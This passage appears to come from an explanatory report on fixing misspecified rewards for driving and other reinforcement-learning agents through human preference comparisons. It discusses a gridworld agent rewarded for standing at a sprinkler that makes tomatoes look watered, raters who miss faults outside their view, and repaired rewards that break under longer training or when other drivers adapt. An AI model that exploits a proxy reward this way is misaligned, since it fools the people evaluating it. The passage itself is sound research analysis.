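The difference matters when one stretch leaves the car in a better position than the other. Suppose one car waits beside a gap that is just opening and earns nothing, but can then complete a merge worth 8 points. Another edges forward for 1 point and gets stuck behind a truck, where it can earn only 3 more. A person who thinks ahead will prefer the waiting car, by 8 points to 4. A program designed on the assumption that people add up only the points within each stretch will assign a higher reward to waiting than to moving, and more judgements of the same kind will strengthen the error.

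For this reason, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues compared full drives in the traffic task. This makes it harder for the program to identify which steps the judge disliked. How best to model the judge's choices is still an open question. In 2026 research on language models, Park and colleagues and Kim and colleagues argued for measuring regret against the agent's normal behaviour instead of perfect behaviour.

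People may also be less consistent than a method expects. In the gridworld, the researchers made their simulated judge behave as if all differences between drives were half as large. A comparison it had got right 90% of the time then came out right only 75%, and the repaired agent did worse. A 10% increase in the noise setting had no visible effect. The method therefore seems to tolerate small random errors, but the experiment did not test a judge who consistently values something the model leaves out.

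### Faults outside the rater's view

The sprinkler in the gridworld makes every tomato look watered, so the faulty proxy rewards the agent for standing there. The simulated judge was not misled because it used the true reward. A person who saw only the same picture might have believed the tomatoes were watered.

A passenger may not notice when a merge forces the driver behind to brake. Such a passenger will judge the two merges much as the proxy does and prefer the forced one about 73 times in 100, or in about 264 of 361 comparisons. Preference-based repair would treat those pairs as evidence that the proxy was right, and its loss would discourage correcting them. Collecting more judgements would average out random noise, but not this error.

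The Warwick experiment avoided part of the problem by asking the person the car might endanger. It also showed how hard it is to judge one aspect of driving on its own. Cars that headed the wrong way or kept closely to the direct path received the most extreme speed ratings, so participants may not have been rating speed alone.

In *Neuro-Cognitive Reward Modeling for Human-Centered Autonomous Vehicle Control*, Zhuang, Chang and colleagues (2026) use drivers' brain activity instead of explicit judgements. They recorded this activity in a virtual-reality simulator, including responses to a car ahead braking suddenly, and used data from 20 participants. A neural network learned to predict from images of the scene whether the driver's brain would respond strongly, and the driving agent lost reward in proportion to the prediction. Zhuang and colleagues report that this improved collision avoidance.

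The approach could detect alarm that people would not think to report. But the agent's only view came from a forward camera with a 90-degree field of view, which could not show a driver braking behind the car. The signal also came from the people driving the car, who may feel no alarm when someone else has to brake.

### Training too long on a repaired reward

A repaired reward can work for the policy that people judged but fail for one that trains longer. This risk was known before the recent repair methods. McKinney and colleagues showed in 2023 that rewards learned during training can fail when a new agent is trained on them from scratch. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues tested their repaired rewards by training new policies with different random seeds, then continuing well past the original amount of training.

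The extra training did no harm in traffic and improved the results in a simulation of epidemic policy. In a simulation of insulin dosing, where the original training had lasted 150 iterations, performance eventually worsened.

They therefore recommend training a new policy for about as long as the policies used during the repair. This is sensible, but it ties the reward to one length of training, as manual tuning does. An agent that trains longer may discover behaviour that no one has compared, for which the network's correction is only an extrapolation. A designer could continue the comparisons as training goes on, but this would require more human judgements.

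### When other drivers adapt to the repaired agent

A repair can also fail because the traffic changes. Suppose people consistently prefer negotiated merges to forced ones. Their choices show that forcing is worse, but not by how much, and the method subtracts 2 points from the reward for forcing. The repaired reward is 7 points for forcing and 8 for negotiating, so the agent negotiates. The true reward for forcing is only 4, but the error does not change the agent's choice while every driver makes room.

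Drivers may then learn that this car backs off if they hold their position. If a failed negotiation earns nothing and only 70% of drivers still make room, negotiating earns 5.6 points on average. The repaired reward now favours forcing, by 7 to 5.6, while the true reward still favours negotiating, by 5.6 to 4. The repaired reward becomes misspecified again once fewer than 87.5% of drivers make room, although nobody's preferences have changed. Below 50%, even the true reward favours forcing, and the designer has to decide whether that reward reflects what people want.

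The old judgements are still valid for the drives that people compared, but those drives include too few of the encounters that now matter, such as meeting a driver who refuses to yield. The designer would have to record the agent in the changed traffic and ask people to judge the new drives.

None of these experiments lets surrounding drivers learn from repeated encounters with a car whose reward has been repaired. The simulated drivers in the blocked-ramp test follow fixed rules, and the oncoming cars in the left-turn test by Zhuang and colleagues never yield, whatever the agent does.

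The Warwick participants could change how they crossed the road over 50 encounters, and some seemed to stand still just to watch the car. The researchers saw no clear attempts to exploit the car, and participants who rated it as safer did not cross more confidently. But the car kept changing between encounters, so participants had little chance to learn how any one car behaved. A better test would have the same people drive around one repaired agent for several days, then retrain the agent in the traffic they produced by the end.
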